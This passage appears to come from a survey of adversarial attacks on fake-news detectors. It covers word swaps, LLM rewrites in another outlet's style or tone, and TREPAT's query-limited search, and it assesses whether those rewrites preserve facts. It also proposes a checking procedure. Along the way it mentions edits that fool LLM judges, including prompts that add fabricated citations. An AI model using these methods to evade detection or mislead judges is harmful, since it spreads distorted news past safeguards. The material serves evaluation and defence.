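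People can also write answers that get a higher score from a model judge without being better, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They found that the risk depends heavily on the judge model and its instructions. An attack that uses the judge during its search has a similar problem, because the search may find texts that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### A checking procedure for a news article

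A researcher usually has both the original article and the edited one, so a checker can compare them directly instead of relying on a similarity score. The checks that need the least compute should come first. Sharma and colleagues found it impractical to run their language-model judge on each of the thousands of candidates in a word-level search, so they used cosine similarity during the search and the judge at the end.

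1. List every difference between the two versions, including the underlying character codes. This finds misspellings, look-alike letters, invisible characters and all swapped words. It doesn't show which differences matter, and for a complete rewrite the list is too long to be useful.
2. Compare names, numbers, dates, units and quotations exactly, together with negations and words of certainty such as "believe" and "may". This catches seven of the nine edits to the Nordal item. It misses the changed source and the changed cause, and it wrongly rejects "fourteen" for "14", so a person or a later step has to review the rejections.
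3. Extract the claims from both versions and test each pair for entailment in both directions. Record the source and the certainty of every claim, and fail the article if any pair fails. This should catch the other two edits, as well as "houses" for "homes", reversed roles and accusations that the attack has added.
4. Give a language model each changed passage with the paragraphs around it, and tell it to list any differences in meaning instead of giving a score. Repeat this with a different model and different instructions. This can catch slanted wording, such as "agitator" for "official", and misleading headlines like the one about the Senate.
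5. Run a grammar checker and compare perplexity with the original. These catch broken sentences and out-of-place words. Sentence-level similarity can help here too, but only in one direction. A low score is a reason to read the sentence, while a high score isn't evidence that its facts are correct.
6. Have people read everything that the earlier steps flagged and a random sample of what passed. They should compare the versions statement by statement. This catches errors that the programs share, and the random sample shows how often such errors get through.

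The size of that sample limits what the researcher can claim. If readers find no changed facts in n randomly chosen articles, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. With a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the articles that passed could still contain errors. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 articles with no changed facts.

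## Do rewrites by language models keep the facts better?

Since 2023, several attacks on news detectors have used a language model to rewrite the whole article. A list of every difference is then of little use. But unlike a word-swapping program, a language model can follow a plain-English instruction to keep the facts.

An early method combined the two approaches. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, ranked the words much as TextFooler does, but asked a language model for the synonyms. They gave the model the whole sentence and told it to preserve the meaning and grammar. Their program also skipped the names of people, places and companies.

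Two people gave 89.1% of the altered reviews their original label, almost the same as for unaltered reviews (90.2%), and suspected a computer's involvement in only 13.0%. For TextFooler under the same constraints, the figures were 78.3% and 56.5%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 46 reviews, but the gap in suspicion is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the attack succeeded less often than TextFooler, on 25.5% of film-review sentences compared with 31.4%.

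### Rewriting an article in another outlet's style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite whole articles instead of individual words. They had it rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones in the style of a tabloid, either the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. They measured the effect on 13 detectors by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses articles of a class or puts the wrong articles in it. The largest drop was 38.3 points.

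The table shows F1 scores for a RoBERTa-based detector on LUN, a collection of ordinary news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The detector scored 82.12 on the unaltered articles.

| Style of the real news | Fake news in CNN style | Fake news in *New York Times* style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *National Enquirer* | 52.47 | 53.62 |
| *The Sun* | 68.31 | 69.46 |

Changing the tabloid moves the score by about 16 points, while changing the mainstream outlet moves it by about 1. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from real news that now reads like a tabloid, which doesn't help someone trying to evade detection.

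The labels of the tabloid versions are also doubtful. The prompt did not require GPT-3.5 to keep the facts, so it may have exaggerated true reports to make them more exciting. A detector that classifies such a report as fake could be correct.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports tests of a LLaMA model on what appear to be the same sets of rewrites. The model was right about 37% of the time with the first tabloid's style and 59% with the second's. The first result is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the style steers the model to the wrong answer. But the researchers cannot yet rule out that the rewrites are simply unusual text, which would confuse the model on any task.

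Wu and colleagues did check a gentler set of rewrites, which they made in an "objective and professional" tone to train their own detector, SheepDog. GPT-3.5 summarised the central claim of one version of each article, then judged whether the other version entailed it. It judged that 86–89% of articles passed, depending on the dataset and which version was summarised. On the celebrity-news dataset GossipCop, 86.20% passed in one direction and 89.17% in the other, so the share that passed both could be anywhere from 75% to 86%. The same model did the rewriting, summarising and judging, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

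The example printed in the paper is a gossip article about one of Barack Obama's daughters. The rewrite sounds more reliable than the original, partly because it claims less. The model changed "a month ago" to "not long ago" and "new reports" to "sources", and it added "allegedly" to something the original had stated as fact. The original headline said that the police had caught her, while the new one says only that her activities "raise concerns".

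### Cutting a rephrasing into small edits

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes TREPAT, a four-step method that derives smaller edits from rephrasings.

1. **Split the text.** The program divides it into sentences or long phrases, because small language models often leave out parts of anything longer.
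2. **Rephrase each piece.** A language model writes five versions of it, under an instruction to make as few changes as possible and preserve the meaning.
3. **Separate the changes.** The program compares each version with the original. A rephrased sentence about food prices yields three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". The program discards pure additions, pure deletions and very large changes.
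4. **Search.** The program tries the changes in different combinations, keeping the five most promising versions at each stage, until the victim's answer changes.

The researchers allowed 50 queries per text, since estimates of how many posts a social network accepts from one user range from 10 to 100 a day. BERT-Attack had changed about 90% of answers with no query limit. Under this limit, it used up its queries ranking the words and failed on every hyperpartisan news article. TREPAT changed a BERT classifier's answer on 18.5% of the articles, and a simpler version that submitted whole rephrasings changed it on 30.0%.

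Two linguists then compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best word-swapping attack for each task and victim, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT when they had a preference.

| Type of text | Better at keeping the meaning | More natural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda sentences | 64% | 53% |
| Claims with evidence | 66% | 40% |
| Rumour threads | 69% | 52% |
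| News articles | 75% | 59% |

This is the most direct evidence that rephrasings keep the meaning better than word swaps. But it shows only which of two texts was better, and the better one could still contain an error. The result for news comes from at most 44 articles. The instructions told the linguists to treat a changed number as less serious in a partisan article than in a claim, so the 75% is weak evidence about whether details were kept.

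One sentence in the test says that Sleipnir, the horse of the Norse god Odin, has "eight legs". BERT-Attack changed this to "six legs", while TREPAT wrote "eight hooves!", which is odd wording but keeps the number. In the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, BERT-Attack changed the film's year from 1986 to 1987. TREPAT kept the year but called the film an "american 1986 american movie".

TREPAT loses facts too. One text said that the San Francisco 49ers selected the American football player Colin Kaepernick in the second round of the 2011 draft. TREPAT's version leaves out the team and the round, and says twice that he "was selected by" the draft. Cutting up the rephrasings may cause some of these errors, because a change that fits a rephrased sentence may not fit when the rest of the original sentence is kept.

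Przybyła and colleagues also noticed that language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. Their filters removed most of these, but a program without such filters could make a report of a violent crime sound much less serious.

### Telling the model to keep the facts

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, which introduces the AdSent detector, uses a prompt that asks for a positive, negative or neutral version of an article and adds "but do not change any facts!", an instruction missing from the SheepDog attack. The prompt also tells the model not to summarise or expand the text.

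A misinformation expert compared 30 rewrites (ten neutral, ten positive and ten negative in tone) with the original political articles and failed any rewrite that changed a fact. All ten neutral rewrites passed, but only seven negative ones did, and the positive ones fell in between. Most of the negative rewrites that failed had altered quotations.

Quotations are a weak point because they often carry much of the emotion in a news report. A model asked to make the item about Nordal Chemicals more negative might change "We warned managers about that valve" to "We begged managers to fix that valve", which suits the tone but misquotes Reyes.

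*MANTIS* (2026) uses much more detailed instructions. Its benchmark contains six rewrites of each article, two for each of three aspects of presentation.

| Aspect | One version | The other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing style | Mainstream newsroom | Popular tabloid |
| Emotion | Neutral | Stronger, but suited to the event |
| Framing | Useful public information | Written to attract attention and sharing |

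If T(x) is the rewrite of article x, and c gives an article's core claim, each rewrite has to satisfy

c(T(x)) = c(x).

The prompt also requires the model to keep the main actors and all important organisations, places, numbers, dates, negations, causes, sources and degrees of certainty. If the model keeps a quotation, it must copy it word for word, and it may not turn reported speech into a quotation. All nine edits to the Nordal item would break these rules.

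Two people checked 60 pairs of articles, 30 in English and 30 in Chinese. They found that 58 rewrites kept the factual claims, 57 showed the intended change in presentation, and 56 did both.

### How much can such small checks show?

A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with a sample. If a share p of n rewrites passes, and z is 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

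When every rewrite passes, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For ten out of ten, that is 10/13.84, or 72%.

| Rewrites checked | Passed | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdSent, neutral tone | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| AdSent, negative tone | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| MANTIS, all six kinds | 58 of 60 | 89–99% |

The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than the 58 out of 60. Even the larger sample is consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in nine. The interval also assumes that the checkers made no mistakes.

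*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) has a similar problem. The researchers rewrote 50 real entertainment articles in the style of harder news and reviewed ten of the pairs. Nine kept the key facts well enough for the study, which gives an interval of 60–98% for the share of rewrites that do so.

Both larger projects also tested whether a language model could do the checking. In the AdSent study, a small LLaMA model agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.66. In *MANTIS*, GPT-5-mini rewrote the English articles and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the Chinese ones, and each then judged the other's rewrites. Their judgments agreed with the human ones at 0.79.

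The gap between kappas of 0.66 and 0.79 means very little, because so few rewrites had changed a fact. On the 60 MANTIS pairs, a kappa of 0.79 is consistent with a judge that rejected both faulty rewrites and one good one, and so agreed with people on 59 pairs. A judge whose only error was missing one of the two faulty rewrites would also agree on 59 pairs, but its kappa would be 0.66.

The reported agreement between the two human checkers, also 0.79, does not fit the other counts. They disagreed on three pairs, and only two rewrites failed in the end. If both checkers rejected at most those two, their kappa cannot exceed 0.55.

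### Is the detector wrong when its answer changes?

For its main test, the AdSent study made the tone of real articles negative and that of fake ones positive. On the political dataset PolitiFact, the F1 of the RoBERTa detector fell from 81.33 to 59.82, a drop of 21.51 points. SheepDog lost 11.48 points, and two general language models lost about 5 each.

The perfect score for facts was for the neutral rewrites, so it doesn't apply to this test. The test set has 45 real and 45 fake articles, so a drop of 21.51 points means roughly 19 more wrong answers. If three in ten negative rewrites changed a fact, as in the expert's sample, about 13 or 14 of the real articles would now contain something false. In the worst case, most of RoBERTa's apparent new errors would be rejections of articles that had become inaccurate, but nobody checked how many were.

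A LLaMA model correctly identified 22 of the fake articles before they were rewritten. It accepted 10 of those 22 as real after a neutral rewrite, compared with 4 after a positive rewrite and 2 after a negative one. The neutral tone therefore worked best for evading detection and, in the small sample, also preserved the facts best.

*MANTIS* measures the share of correct answers that become wrong on at least one of three rewrites. For fake articles, these are the mainstream, neutral and public-information versions, and for real articles they are the other three of the six versions. The MANTIS detector trains on each original article together with whichever of the article's six rewrites it currently classifies worst.

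| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| MANTIS | 7.5% | 5.1% |

Different rewrites made the Llama model misclassify different articles. On GossipCop, it misclassified 41 articles only after the change of style, 42 only after the change of emotion and 82 only after the change of framing.

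Counting three rewrites per article also gives the rewriting model three chances to make a mistake. If 96.7% of rewrites keep the claims and the mistakes are independent, about 10% of articles have at least one faulty rewrite (1 − 0.967³). That is more than the 5.1% and 7.5% of answers that the MANTIS detector still lost. Many faulty rewrites would leave the correct label unchanged, so they may explain few of these losses, but the published check is too small to rule them out as the cause.

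The two projects got different results for emotional rewrites. With the MANTIS rewrites, RoBERTa's F1 on PolitiFact did not drop, going from 89.79 to 89.86. The rewriting instructions could explain some of the difference. A model that must make good news sound negative has to distort something, while the MANTIS prompt specifies emotion that suits the event. The projects also used different rewrites of the fake articles and separately trained copies of RoBERTa.

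### What a rewrite can leave out or add

An article can keep its core claim and still lose many details. An invented rewrite of the Nordal item might read:

> A chemical plant in Port Elster has closed after a fire that hurt more than a dozen workers. Investigators suspect a faulty valve, which a union official says staff had reported earlier this year. The company said the smoke was safe.

This version leaves out the names of the company and the official, both dates and the exact number of injured, though most readers would say it is the same story. It also turns the quotation into reported speech, and "staff had reported" omits that anyone warned the managers. "Safe" is a stronger claim than "not toxic". This version would probably pass a check of the core claim but should fail a check of every statement.

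A new tone can also add a claim. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) edited chatbots' answers to get higher scores from language models acting as judges. They say their edits preserve the meaning, and they had GPT-5 rate this from −1 to 1.

| Edit | Meaning preserved |
| --- | --- |
| Longer wording | 1.000 |
| An irrelevant detail | 0.950 |
| A claim that many others agree | 0.940 |
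| A cheerful tone | 0.887 |
| An appeal to authority | 0.717 |

The edit for authority scored lowest, which makes sense because its prompt tells the model to add a fabricated book citation. In a news article, that would be a false source. The cheerful tone carries a similar risk. One example describes a trial as "a wonderful success", which also makes a claim about the result.

Even these scores may be too high. The prompt for the claim of wide agreement uses an invented statistic as its example, that 80% of earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks, yet edits of this kind still scored 0.940. Yang and colleagues report no human ratings of meaning, and the texts were not news, so the scores are better evidence of which edits are risky than of how often they would introduce errors into an article.

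### Rewrites and word swaps compared

| | Word-level edits | Rewrites of whole articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Often awkward | Usually good |
| Typical factual error | A wrong name, number or date | A lost detail, altered quotation or different certainty |
| Share that passed human checks | 7–14% of successful edits to claims, for three word-replacing teams | 70–100% of small samples |
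| How to find the changes | Compare the texts word by word | Compare them statement by statement |
| Queries to the victim | Often hundreds or thousands | As few as one |

Rewrites are probably more faithful, but the percentages in the table exaggerate the difference. The competition's judges saw only altered claims that had fooled a classifier, while the checkers in the AdSent and MANTIS projects also saw rewrites that had not. Unfaithful rewrites and unfaithful synonyms are both more likely to change a classifier's answer, so judging only the successful claims made the competition's alterations look less faithful than they were overall.

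Suppose that 3.3% of rewrites are unfaithful, as in the MANTIS sample, and that 60% of these change the answer, compared with 10% of the faithful ones. The 60% and 10% are invented. About 17% of the rewrites that change the answer would then be unfaithful, which is much higher than 3.3% but still far lower than the word-replacing teams' rate.

The instructions also matter a great deal. When Cen and colleagues told models to drop or weaken details, nearly every successful rewrite lost the original claim.

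Evidence on fluency is limited. The linguists who compared TREPAT with word swaps slightly preferred TREPAT's language in most tasks, but preferred the word swaps for claims. The checks in SheepDog, AdSent and MANTIS did not test whether readers would suspect a rewritten article. Readers also have no odd word to notice when a rewrite omits a date or softens an accusation.

Word swaps are easier to check than full rewrites. If an attack changes 15 words in an article, an editor can look at all 15. After a full rewrite, the editor has to match every statement with its source and look for missing statements. TREPAT offers a compromise, since it produces a list of small changes before the search begins. A program could reject every change that touches a name, number, date or quotation. A person or a better judge would still have to notice that "has caused" describes a finished event, unlike "is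 resulting in".
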